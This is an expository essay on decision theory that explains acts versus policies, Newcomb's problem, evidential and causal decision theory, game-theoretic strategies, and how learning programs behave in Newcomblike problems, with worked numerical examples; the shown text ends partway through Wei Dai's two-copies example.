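# What a policy is in decision theory, and when in an agent's life it is chosen

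## Acts, policies and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and what she wants. Decision theorists usually evaluate acts, where an act is what the agent does on one occasion. Some theorists instead evaluate policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation, or each decision problem, that the agent might face. "Take an umbrella whenever the forecast is for rain" is a policy, and taking one this morning is an act that falls under it. Whether a theorist starts from acts or policies hardly matters for most everyday choices, but it begins to matter when other people can foresee how the agent will choose and act on what they foresee. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, over which philosophers have disagreed since 1969.

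### Expected utility and conditioning

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take her umbrella on a long walk. Her two possible acts are taking it and leaving it. The two possible states are rain and no rain, where a state is something outside her control that helps determine the outcome. An outcome is what she ends up with and cares about. She gives rain a probability of 0.6, and each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much she wants it.

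| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, unencumbered: 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If they were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, she would rank the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility (4.4, compared with 4 for taking it).

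Now let her hear a forecast. To condition on an observation is to replace one's probabilities with probabilities given what one has observed, and the rule for doing so is a ratio:

P(rain | dry forecast) = P(rain and dry forecast) / P(dry forecast)

Suppose she had given a probability of 0.1 to a dry forecast followed by rain and 0.3 to a dry forecast followed by no rain. The total probability of a dry forecast was therefore 0.4, and once she hears one, her probability of rain falls to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella is now 7.5, and that of taking it is still 5.

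She could also have decided the night before, by adopting the policy of leaving the umbrella on a dry forecast and taking it on a wet one. The policy's ex ante value, meaning its value before she sees the forecast, is 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 5 = 6, which is more than always taking the umbrella (5) or always leaving it (4). She would make the same choice for each forecast whether she decided in the evening or at the door.

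### Two readings of "the probability given the act"

An umbrella has no effect on the weather, but many acts do change the chances of the states that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the case of a student who reasons that if he is going to pass his exam, studying is wasted effort, and that if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too, so that he had better not study. His argument has the form that decision theorists call dominance: one option is better than another in every state. It goes wrong because studying makes passing more likely. The weights in the average therefore have to be the probabilities of the outcomes *if* the agent performs the act in question. Writing P_a(o) for the probability of outcome o if she does a, and U(o) for its utility, the general formula is

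EU(a) = Σ P_a(o) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

P_a has two main interpretations. Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes it to be the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), so an agent judges an act by how likely good outcomes are given that she does it. Causal decision theory (CDT) takes it to measure how far the act would bring the outcome about. The two can differ because one event may be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads next time, though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

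When the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, as rain is of carrying an umbrella, the two theories normally lead to the same choice. They also do so in the student's case, because studying both causes passing and is a sign of it. For the theories to lead to different choices, an act must be a sign of something good but do nothing to produce it.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced such a case to philosophy in 1969 and credited it to a physicist, William Newcomb. An agent has two boxes before her. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Some time ago, a predictor studied her and predicted her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box and left it empty if he expected her to two-box. Nothing she does now can change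 what the box contains. She knows all of this, and that he is right 99% of the time, both about people who one-box and about people who two-box.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Barnett presents another version of Newcomb's problem in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford master's thesis from about 2018 that was not peer reviewed. He addresses when a policy is chosen more directly than most of the literature does. In his version, a psychologist stops the agent on a Monday and offers her a $1,000 bill. On the Friday before, he paid $1,000,000 into her bank account if he thought she would refuse the bill, and nothing if he thought she would accept. The payoffs are the same as with the boxes, but the dates make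 it clearer that the prediction was made before the agent acts.

The case needs two further conditions. The agent must care only about the money, in proportion to its amount, so that dollars can stand in for utilities. And nothing she knows about herself should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given whichever act she takes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, shows how easily a story can violate the second condition. If a contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and knows that the predictor asked her only whether she is one and that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. She then can't use the 99% figure to estimate what she would find in it by one-boxing.

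With the conditions in place the evidential calculation is short. Given that she one-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.99, and given that she two-boxes, with probability 0.01:

EU(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. Neal calculates that, with these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, which is barely better than chance.

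The causal calculation begins from the fact that the act has no influence on the contents of the box. Let x be the agent's probability, before she acts, that the million is there. Since neither act would change that, x goes into both lines:

EU(one box) = x × $1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = x × $1,001,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000 = x × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever x is, and the accuracy of the predictor has dropped out of the comparison. CDT recommends two-boxing.

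One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Causal decision theorists agree, but deny that this settles which choice is right. The philosopher James Joyce says that the options should be compared from the agent's point of view. A certain sum N is already hers or waiting in the box, and her options are N and N + $1,000. Barnett accepts this reply, although he is a one-boxer. Neal, who thinks two-boxing is right in every version of the case that someone could actually stage today, notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

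### Newcomb's problem as a causal graph

A causal graph shows where the two calculations differ. Its nodes are variables, and its arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a cycle. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes. Barnett takes this framework from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

For Newcomb's problem one might start with four variables: the prediction, the content of the opaque box, the act and the payoff. The prediction causes the content of the box, and the content and the act together cause the payoff. There is no arrow from the act to the prediction, because the prediction came first. But as it stands the graph is incomplete. The act and the prediction match ninety-nine times in a hundred, and graphs of this type have to meet a condition that Barnett calls Sufficiency: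 if two variables are correlated and neither is an effect of the other, some further variable is a cause of both. So there must be something about the agent, already in place when the predictor studied her, that led him to his prediction and later leads her to her act. Barnett labels that variable "policy":

policy → prediction → opaque box → payoff

policy → act → payoff

(His graph also has a node for whether the prediction is accurate, which takes care of the remaining one case in a hundred.)

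In a graph like this the causal theorist's "if she does a" becomes an intervention. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the procedure: find the node for the agent's act, cut the arrows that come into it from its causes, set it to the value under consideration, and let the change run forward along the arrows that lead out of it. Pearl writes this as do(act = a), and CDT's expected utility is then

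EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(act = a)) × U(o).

An intervention is only a way of supposing that the agent performs the act *a*, so Joyce warns against taking the word to mean that somebody tampers with her.

A numerical example shows how intervening differs from conditioning. Suppose that before she deliberates, the agent thinks she is equally likely to be a one-boxing or a two-boxing sort of person. Her probability for the million is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. If she conditions on one-boxing, the act is evidence about the policy that produced it, and so about what the predictor saw, and her probability for the million rises to 0.99. If she intervenes instead, she cuts the arrow from policy to act, so the supposed act is no evidence about the policy and the probability stays at 0.5. The expected value of one-boxing is then $500,000, and that of two-boxing is $501,000.

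### What kind of chooser the agent is

In the graph, the prediction does not depend causally on the act, so the causal theorist is right about that. But the graph also has an arrow from the policy to the prediction, which the causal theorist's calculation leaves out. The predictor responded to something about the agent that also produces her act. Barnett argues that a rational agent who knows this will believe that the prediction has tracked whatever she chooses, and therefore cannot hold the prediction constant while comparing her two acts.

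The point is perhaps easier to see when the predictor is a copy of the agent. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Barnett uses, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are Newcomb's payoffs, with the twin's choice, which has already been made, in place of the prediction. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same, because one way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of her in the same situation and watch. This is fanciful with people but less so with computer programs. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an artificial agent whose programmers know its workings well enough to predict its choices nine times in ten.

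The smoking lesion case counts against concluding that correlation is what matters and that EDT is therefore right. Susan enjoys smoking. She believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a certain lesion tends to cause both, so once one knows whether she has the lesion, her smoking is no further evidence of cancer. EDT is usually taken to imply that she should not smoke, though some of its defenders deny this. But abstaining would not remove the lesion, and Barnett, like the causal theorists, thinks that she should smoke. He distinguishes the case from Newcomb's problem on the grounds that the kind of chooser an agent is affects what the predictor does but not whether she has the lesion. He concludes that the influence that matters is causal, but that it comes from the agent's "having been the kind of agent who takes that action". His theory, policy-based causal decision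 theory, therefore intervenes on the policy node and lets the act follow from it.

Causal decision theorists answer this by distinguishing what is rational before the prediction from what is rational after it. They agree that it pays to be a one-boxer, so an agent with enough warning should cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor examines her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this position, it is rational to cultivate the disposition but irrational to perform the act. Joyce says that once the prediction has been made, it makes no difference what sort of person she is, because taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more. Barnett replies that an agent who decides to one-box thereby chooses to be, and to have been, the kind of agent who one-boxes.

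It is strange that an agent could choose her policy on Monday if the predictor had already identified it the Friday before. Whether this makes sense depends partly on what she chooses when she chooses a policy. It might be a plan for this one problem or a rule for every problem she could meet, and it might be a physical state of her or something more abstract. It also depends on when she chooses it, which might be before the predictor examines her, when she acts, or at no particular time. A further question is what the choice binds her to, since on Monday the money is already in place and she is still free to take all of it.

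## What a policy takes in and what it gives out

A policy is a mathematical function from possible inputs, such as forecasts, to acts. It need not be sensible. *Sequential Decisions*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, has a version of the umbrella problem with three possible forecasts (sunny, cloudy and rainy). The agent can take or leave the umbrella for each forecast, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies, including the foolish one of taking the umbrella only when the forecast is sunny.

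Several fields use such functions, under different names and with different inputs. The inputs matter for Newcomb's problem because they determine how much an agent decides when she chooses a policy.

### What the choice may depend on

The word "policy" comes from dynamic programming, a method that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s for problems that take many steps. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards, adopted the word, and Barnett took it from them through Soares and Fallenstein. In both fields, a policy's usual input is the current state, which is the condition of the agent or her surroundings at a given step. Her own earlier acts may have helped cause that state.

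*Decision Processes*, from the same textbook, gives the example of Sam, who decides each weekend whether to party or relax. He always enjoys partying more, but it makes him more likely to be sick the next weekend.

| Sam's health and act | Reward this weekend | Chance of being healthy next weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, relaxes | 7 | 0.95 |
| Healthy, parties | 10 | 0.7 |
| Sick, relaxes | 0 | 0.5 |
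| Sick, parties | 2 | 0.1 |

With two states and two acts, Sam has four policies. If the weekends go on indefinitely and he gives each one 0.8 times the weight of the one before, his best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick. He doesn't need to remember earlier weekends, because his chances of being healthy next weekend depend only on his present health and what he does now.

If the number of weekends is limited, Sam's best policy depends on how many are left as well as on his health. On the last weekend he should party even if he is sick, because partying gives him 2, relaxing gives him 0, and there is no later weekend to recover for. With two weekends left, relaxing while sick is worth 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 4.8 and partying is worth 2 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2) = 4.24, so he should relax. If he could not tell whether he was sick, he would have to base his choice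 on the whole history of what he had observed and done.

In statistics the input is a sample. Abraham Wald, who recast statistics as a theory of decisions in the 1940s, called a rule of this kind a decision function. Suppose that a buyer tests three items from a large batch and then accepts or rejects the batch. One decision function is to accept if all three items work. If one item in ten is faulty, a buyer who follows it accepts with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and if half are faulty she accepts with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. Wald judged decision functions by figures like these, which cover every sample that the buyer might draw as well as the one she does draw. (*Sequential Decisions* uses "decision function" more narrowly, for the rule that governs a single decision. A policy there consists of one decision function for each decision that the agent will have to make.)

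Game theorists call a policy a strategy. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, define it as a function that assigns an act to every history, or sequence of acts so far, after which it is the player's turn to move. In one of their examples, two people share two identical objects. One proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, neither gets anything. The proposer has three strategies, one for each division. The responder has eight, because each of his strategies has to include an answer to all three proposals. If he had to answer without hearing the proposal, he would have only two. The three histories would then form one information set, a set of points in the game that a player cannot tell apart, and a strategy would assign a single act to the whole set.

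Barnett's policies take much larger inputs. He holds an agent's probabilities and utilities fixed, and points out that her decision theory then determines an act for every decision problem she might face. He calls this mapping from problems to acts a policy. For Barnett, a decision problem consists of the available acts, the possible states and outcomes, and the propositions one can build from them. He reports that the philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed something similar in 2010 under the name "comprehensive strategy". Meacham counts the agent's current probabilities and utilities as part of the problem, and his agent picks the comprehensive strategy that does best according to her initial probabilities.

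The two definitions handle observations differently. For Meacham, an agent who hears a dry forecast changes her probability of rain and so faces a different problem from the one she would have faced after a wet forecast. Barnett holds the probabilities fixed, so he cannot distinguish the two problems this way. He says that the specification of the problem already includes what the agent observes. But his formal description of a problem has no separate entry for observations, so anyone who applies it has to stipulate that choosing after a dry forecast and choosing after a wet one are different problems.

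### How finely to divide policies

If a policy covers every problem an agent might face, choosing one seems a much bigger task than deciding whether to accept $1,000 from a psychologist. With only twenty problems and two acts in each, there would be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, and nearly all the differences between them would concern things unrelated to the psychologist's offer, such as umbrellas and exams.

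Barnett avoids this by treating all policies that agree on the present problem as one. He writes D for the present problem and π(D,a) for the proposition "be the kind of agent that in decision problem D takes action a". In Newcomb's problem there are two acts, so the policy node in the causal graph has only two possible values. In the example with twenty problems, each value would stand for half of the 1,048,576 policies. Barnett's formula for the expected utility of an act is then the causal theorist's formula with the intervention moved from the act to the policy:

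EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(policy = π(D,a))) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

He also stipulates that an agent with the policy π(D,a) performs *a* with probability 1. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the formula therefore gives the same expected utilities as the evidential calculation, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

The coarse division also helps Barnett answer the objection that nobody has the power to choose her policy, since her policy determines her choices. He replies that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each consisting of a problem and an act. An agent who is free to choose her act in D is therefore free to choose which pair for D her policy contains, and in doing so she chooses between two large sets of policies. He adds that people usually argue for one-boxing or two-boxing from general principles that would also apply to other problems. This seems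 right, but it doesn't show that the consequences of having one policy or another are relevant to what the agent should do. Barnett acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could accept the whole argument and still regard those consequences as irrelevant.

A division this coarse works only if nothing else about the agent's policy affects the outcome. Suppose the psychologist had paid in the million only if he expected her to refuse both his bill on Monday and a second bill a month later. Setting the policy to π(D, refuse) would then leave it uncertain whether he had paid, and she would need probabilities for how she would act in the later problem. Barnett discusses a case, Greaves' Gym, in which a finer division of policies would change what his theory recommends. Comprehensive strategies have the opposite difficulty. Barnett notes that an agent who compares them needs a description of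 outcomes detailed enough to distinguish the results of her acts in every problem, not just the one before her.

### Counting policies over two days

It is less obvious whether a policy should take in the agent's own past acts. Suppose the walker hears a forecast of dry or wet weather on Saturday and decides whether to take her umbrella. On Sunday she hears another forecast and decides again.

If the inputs are her observations, there are two possible inputs on Saturday and two acts for each, so she could follow any of 2² = 4 rules. By Sunday she has heard two forecasts, which makes four possible inputs and 2⁴ = 16 rules. Any Saturday rule can be combined with any Sunday rule, so she has 4 × 16 = 64 policies.

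If her Sunday rule also takes in whether she took the umbrella on Saturday, there are eight possible inputs on Sunday and 2⁸ = 256 rules, so the total is 4 × 256 = 1,024. *Sequential Decisions* gives the same figure for an agent who may or may not receive a report, decides whether to check for smoke, and then decides whether to call for help. The number of rules grows very quickly with the number of observations. A single choice between two acts that can depend on *n* two-valued observations allows 2^(2ⁿ) rules, which is more than four billion for five observations.

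The walker has 960 more policies than before, but she can't do anything with them that she couldn't do with the original 64. Suppose that on Saturday she follows the rule of leaving the umbrella on a dry forecast and taking it on a wet one. Only half of the possible Sunday inputs can then occur:

| Saturday's forecast | Saturday's act | Can this happen under her Saturday rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Leaves it | Yes |
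| Dry | Takes it | No |
| Wet | Leaves it | No |
| Wet | Takes it | Yes |

Each row goes with two possible forecasts for Sunday, so four of the eight Sunday inputs are impossible. Changing what her policy assigns to those four inputs doesn't change what she does. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign actions to them, so the 1,024 policies fall into 1,024 / 16 = 64 groups, and all the policies in a group lead to the same behaviour.

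*Sequential Games* (2026), part of a game theory textbook from Bocconi University, proves the general result that two strategies lead to the same course of play, whatever the other players do, exactly when they allow the same histories and assign the same acts at those histories. The number of strategies equivalent to a given one is the product of the numbers of acts available at all the histories that the strategy rules out. Osborne and Rubinstein define a "reduced strategy", which drops the instructions for such histories. The 64 policies above correspond to the walker's reduced strategies.

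### Instructions for situations that cannot arise

Game theorists include extra instructions in a strategy even though the reduced strategies cover all the possible behaviour. A game from *Sequential Games* shows what they use the extra instructions for. A referee puts a dollar on the table. The first player, Ann, can take it, which ends the game, or leave it. If she leaves it, the referee adds a dollar, and the second player, Bob, can take the two dollars or leave them. If he leaves them, Ann can take three dollars or leave them, and if she leaves them, Bob can take four. If Bob leaves the four dollars, they go to Ann.

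Ann has four strategies. In two of them she takes the first dollar, and these two differ only in what she would do if it were her turn with three dollars on the table. That can't happen once she has taken the first dollar, so with either strategy she gets a dollar and Bob gets nothing.

But the instruction about the three dollars matters for whether Ann should take the first dollar. If she leaves it, she gets nothing if Bob takes the two dollars, but she can collect three if he leaves them. What Bob would do depends on what he expects of Ann. If he thinks she would take the three dollars, he should take the two. If he thinks she would leave them, he should wait and take four. So explaining why Ann should take the first dollar requires an assumption about how she would act at a point she never reaches.

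When a strategy tells a player what to do after she departs from her own plan, Osborne and Rubinstein say one can interpret that instruction as the other players' belief about what she would do. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued more broadly that game theorists describe a strategy as a plan of action but do not use it as one. In his view, a strategy in equilibrium (where each player's strategy is a best reply to the others') describes a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal.

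If he is right, some ordinary ways of talking about strategies become doubtful. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that the phrase "choice of a strategy" is problematic, because a player does not choose what other people believe about her. In a game with three or more players, one also has to assume that all the others hold the same belief about how she would act after abandoning her plan. It is hard to see what that belief should be. If Bob was sure that a rational player would take the first dollar, and Ann leaves it, he has to give up one of his assumptions about her. She may be irrational, see the game differently, or have made a mistake, and each explanation would lead him to expect something different from her next.

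There is still a case for reading the instructions as part of a plan, because an agent can make mistakes. If the walker forgets her umbrella on a wet Saturday, contrary to her rule, she still has to decide what to do on Sunday. Each of the 1,024 policies includes an instruction for that situation, which a reduced strategy would omit. This is also the only reading available in her case, because nobody is forming beliefs about her. It doesn't apply to Barnett's agent, at least in the problem she is deciding, because he stipulates that she acts on her policy with probability 1.

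An instruction can still matter even if nobody ever carries it out. Suppose blackmailers leave someone alone because she would refuse to pay. She never has to refuse because the blackmailers choose not to threaten her, not because her own earlier acts rule the situation out. In the terms of *Sequential Games*, a strategy rules out a history only if no behaviour by the other players could lead to it. Refusing and paying are therefore different policies, even among reduced strategies.

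### Random policies

So far each policy has assigned one act to each input. A random policy instead assigns probabilities to the available acts. For example, the walker might toss a coin to choose an act whenever the forecast is wet.

In an ordinary decision problem, she gains nothing by tossing a coin between two policies. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the policies' expected utilities, which can't be higher than the better of the two. In the umbrella problem with one forecast, following the forecast was worth 6 and always taking the umbrella was worth 5, so tossing a coin between them would be worth 5.5. In games, though, being unpredictable can help. If a goalkeeper always dives to the same side, penalty takers will soon shoot to the other.

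A player can randomise over several steps by choosing a whole strategy at random at the start, which is a mixed strategy, or by randomising separately each time she has to act, which is a behaviour strategy. Suppose the walker tosses a coin on Friday night to decide between always taking the umbrella and always leaving it. She will then do the same thing on both days. If she tosses a new coin each morning instead, there is an even chance that she will do different things on the two days. She could get the same result as the Friday toss by tossing a coin on Saturday morning and repeating Saturday's act on Sunday, but then her Sunday rule would need Saturday's act as an input. Her past act was redundant as an input only because her policy was not random, whereas under a random policy it carries information about how the coin fell.

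Barnett's π(D,a) covers only definite acts. If someone planned to toss a coin to decide whether to accept the psychologist's bill, her policy would be neither of the two values of Barnett's policy node. The usual description of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify what the psychologist would do in her case.

### Policies, programs and dispositions

Two programs can compute the same policy in different ways. One program for Sam could be a table with two entries, "party" for healthy and "relax" for sick. Another could store the chances and rewards, work out the values of his acts for one weekend, then for two, and so on until the values hardly change, and then choose the act with the highest value. In *Decision Processes*, the values settle at 35.71 for being healthy and 23.81 for being sick. The second program is longer and slower, but it would adjust if somebody changed Sam's rewards, while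 the table would stay the same. As long as the rewards don't change, both programs compute the same function from Sam's health to his acts, so they have the same policy.

A disposition differs from a function in that it is a tendency a particular agent has over some period. She can acquire it and lose it, and it can be strong or weak. A function has no duration, and an agent who loses her nerve stops acting as it prescribes but doesn't change it. *Sequential Games* makes a related distinction between a strategy as a complete description of how a player would behave given her information and a strategy as the plan she has in mind. These coincide for a player who would always carry out her plan. To guarantee this, the textbook includes a setup in which each player hands her strategy to a trustworthy agent or writes it into a computer program, which then acts for her.

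An agent who plans to refuse the psychologist's bill but would grab it as soon as she saw it has one policy as her plan and another as her behaviour. A good predictor would respond to her behaviour. Barnett's stipulation about probability 1 shows that his policies describe behaviour too. (When philosophers of planning write about "personal policies", they mean general intentions, which belong with plans.)

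The act an agent performs is her policy's output for one input, and it reveals little about the outputs for other inputs. On a day with a rainy forecast, a person who always brings an umbrella does the same thing as a person who brings one only when rain is forecast. Barnett's theory still recommends an act, because the agent looks for the best policy and then applies it to the problem she faces. He rejects the complaint that he has replaced the question of what to do with the question of what kind of agent to be, arguing that he has changed only how the agent evaluates her acts.

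These distinctions matter for Newcomb's problem because a predictor could base his prediction on several things. In the version Barnett uses, the psychologist may know of a gene that determines the agent's choice, or he may have studied her childhood or her responses to Rorschach tests. If the agent is a computer program, the predictor might have read its code or only watched it deal with similar offers.

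A predictor who goes by behaviour will treat two agents alike if they have the same policy, even if their programs differ. He also cannot learn what they would do in situations that their own acts exclude. He could watch Ann take the first dollar a thousand times without finding out what she would do with three. A predictor who reads her program could find out, and Bob would then not have to rely on a mere belief about it. But such a predictor might also treat agents with the same policy differently. For example, he could pay the million only to agents who look up their answers in a table. An agent's payoff would then depend on her program as well as her policy, so nobody could say which policy is best without specifying the program that computes it.

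## When choosing a whole policy differs from choosing each act

In most decision problems, nobody predicts the agent's policy or reads her program. Her policy then affects what she gets only through the acts she performs, and she does equally well whether she chooses the whole policy in advance or chooses each act when she has to. The proof of this equivalence is short but relies on several assumptions, and when she chooses can matter only if one of them fails.

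### The ordinary case

Suppose that an agent will make one observation, *o*, and then act. Let P(o) be her probability of making that observation, and let EU(a | o) be the expected utility of act *a* after she has conditioned on it. If she follows policy π, she will respond to *o* with the act π(o). Before she observes anything, the value of π is therefore

V(π) = Σ P(o) × EU(π(o) | o), summed over the observations o.

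The act that π assigns to an observation appears only in the term for that observation, so she can maximise each term separately. P(o) is a fixed number, so the term for *o* is largest when π(o) is an act with the highest expected utility given *o*. She would choose such an act anyway if she waited, observed *o*, conditioned on it and then decided. The best policies are therefore exactly those that assign a best act to every observation she might make. (An observation with probability zero adds nothing to the sum, so a best policy can assign any act to it.)

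Suppose a walker gives rain a probability of 0.3. A rainy forecast has probability 0.8 if it is going to rain and 0.1 if it is going to stay dry. Her utilities are 70 for having an umbrella in the rain, 80 for carrying one on a dry day, 100 for a dry day without one, and 0 for getting wet. The probability of a rainy forecast is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Conditioning on a rainy forecast raises her probability of rain to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77, and conditioning on a dry one lowers it to 0.06 / 0.69, or about 0.09.

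| Forecast | Act | Expected utility given the forecast | Multiplied by the forecast's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (0.31) | Take umbrella | 72.3 | 22.4 |
| Rain (0.31) | Leave umbrella | 22.6 | 7.0 |
| Dry (0.69) | Take umbrella | 79.1 | 54.6 |
| Dry (0.69) | Leave umbrella | 91.3 | 63.0 |

A policy's value is the sum of one number from the first two rows of the last column and one from the last two rows. Following the forecast is worth 22.4 + 63.0 = 85.4. Always taking the umbrella is worth 77, always leaving it is worth 70, and doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests is worth 61.6. She can compare these four totals on Friday night, or she can wait for the forecast and compare two rows. The second method saves a lot of work when there are many possible observations. With twenty observations and two acts for each, she compares twenty pairs of acts instead of more than a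 million policies.

The walker's policy is dynamically consistent, meaning that the plan she judges best beforehand is still the one she judges best when the time comes to carry it out. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, define this property for statisticians, who choose a rule before they see their data. Statisticians have long known that rules chosen by expected utility have it. Lim and Park also state an easily missed assumption, that the agent can combine policies freely. Given any two policies she could follow, she must also be able to follow one after some observations and the other after the rest.

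Suppose the walker belongs to a club whose members must declare on Friday either that they will always carry an umbrella or that they never will. She declares that she always will, because that policy is worth 77 and never carrying one is worth 70. If the forecast is then for a dry day, she will wish she could leave the umbrella at home, since that would be worth 91.3 and taking it is worth 79.1. Her best available policy includes an act that is not the best one, because the club does not let her choose a policy that depends on the forecast.

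The proof extends to an agent who acts several times, even if her earlier acts affect what she observes later, as Sam's parties affect his health. She starts from her last decision. Her earlier acts influence how likely she is to reach that point, but her act there influences only what comes afterwards, so she can choose that act by its expected utility given everything she has seen and done. She then works out the decision before it, treating the later choice as settled. This requires what game theorists call perfect recall. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) define this to mean that whenever an agent cannot tell two points in a problem apart, she has had the same sequence of information and acts on the way to each. They say that an agent with perfect recall has no reason to make a decision at one time rather than another.

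Barnett's theory also agrees with ordinary causal decision theory in problems like the walker's. Her policy affects the outcome only through her act, so intervening on the policy gives the same expected utilities as intervening on the act.

### When the world responds to the policy

The proof assumes that P(o) and EU(a | o) do not depend on the agent's policy. Newcomb's problem violates this assumption if one calculates expected utility by intervening on the act. The only possible observation is the offer, but the probability that the opaque box is full still depends on the policy.

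Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study what happens when programs learn by trial and error in problems of this kind. In their everyday example, an engineer has a self-driving car choose at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the engineer may find that careful driving is better overall. But if many such cars are on the road and people learn that they always drive carefully, some people will cut in front of them. The engineer's experiment measured the effects of careful acts but could not show the effects of a careful policy that other drivers know about.

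Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has smaller prizes and lets the agent randomise. If she one-boxes with probability *p*, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*. The opaque box is worth 10 if it is full, and the transparent box is worth 5.

Average reward for one-boxing = 10p

Average reward for two-boxing = 10p + 5

Average reward for the policy = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

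For any given *p*, two-boxing gives a reward 5 higher than one-boxing. But the value of the policy rises with *p*, so the best policy is to one-box every time, which gives a reward of 10.

The programs that Bell and colleagues consider keep an estimate of the reward from each act in each state. They mostly choose the act with the highest estimate and occasionally try the others. Suppose such a program one-boxes nineteen times out of twenty. The box is then full 95% of the time, so one-boxing earns 9.5 on average and two-boxing earns 14.5. The program learns this and switches to two-boxing. Once it two-boxes nineteen times out of twenty, the averages fall to 0.5 and 5.5. Two-boxing is still ahead by 5, so the program keeps doing it, although its average reward per round has dropped from 9.75 to 5.25.

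Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every act it might select has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that if a program's estimates become accurate and it eventually stops choosing acts it estimates to be worse, it can settle only on ratifiable policies. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is two-boxing. The result requires the program to keep trying every act, however rarely. If it stops two-boxing early enough, it may never learn that two-boxing pays more, and it can then settle on one-boxing.

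Working backwards from the last decision fails here too. That method uses Bellman's equation, in which the value of a state under the best policy equals the value of the best act available there. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the best policy is worth 10, but given that policy, the best act is two-boxing, which is worth 15.

A best policy can also be ratifiable. In the problem Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts the man's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find him. The man does best by giving each city an even chance. He then survives half the time, and neither city is better than the other, so the policy is ratifiable. Some learning programs still can't settle on it, because their method always gives one act most of the probability.

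These theorems concern what certain programs can learn, and they do not show that two-boxing is rational. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational agent's policy has to be ratifiable. The theorems also assume a predictor who responds to the agent's probabilities. Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, he predicts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way he can't foresee. The average reward then depends only on the act, as it does in Sam's problem. A program that faced the $1,000,000 version repeatedly would learn to one-box, because one-boxing earns far more on average.

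### Two copies who must choose differently

The second failure occurs when the result of an act after one observation depends on what the agent would do after a different observation. Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory (UDT), described a simple case in 2010. Someone copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy has to choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

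A policy here assigns an option to each number, so there are four policies:

| Choice on seeing 1 | Choice on seeing 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

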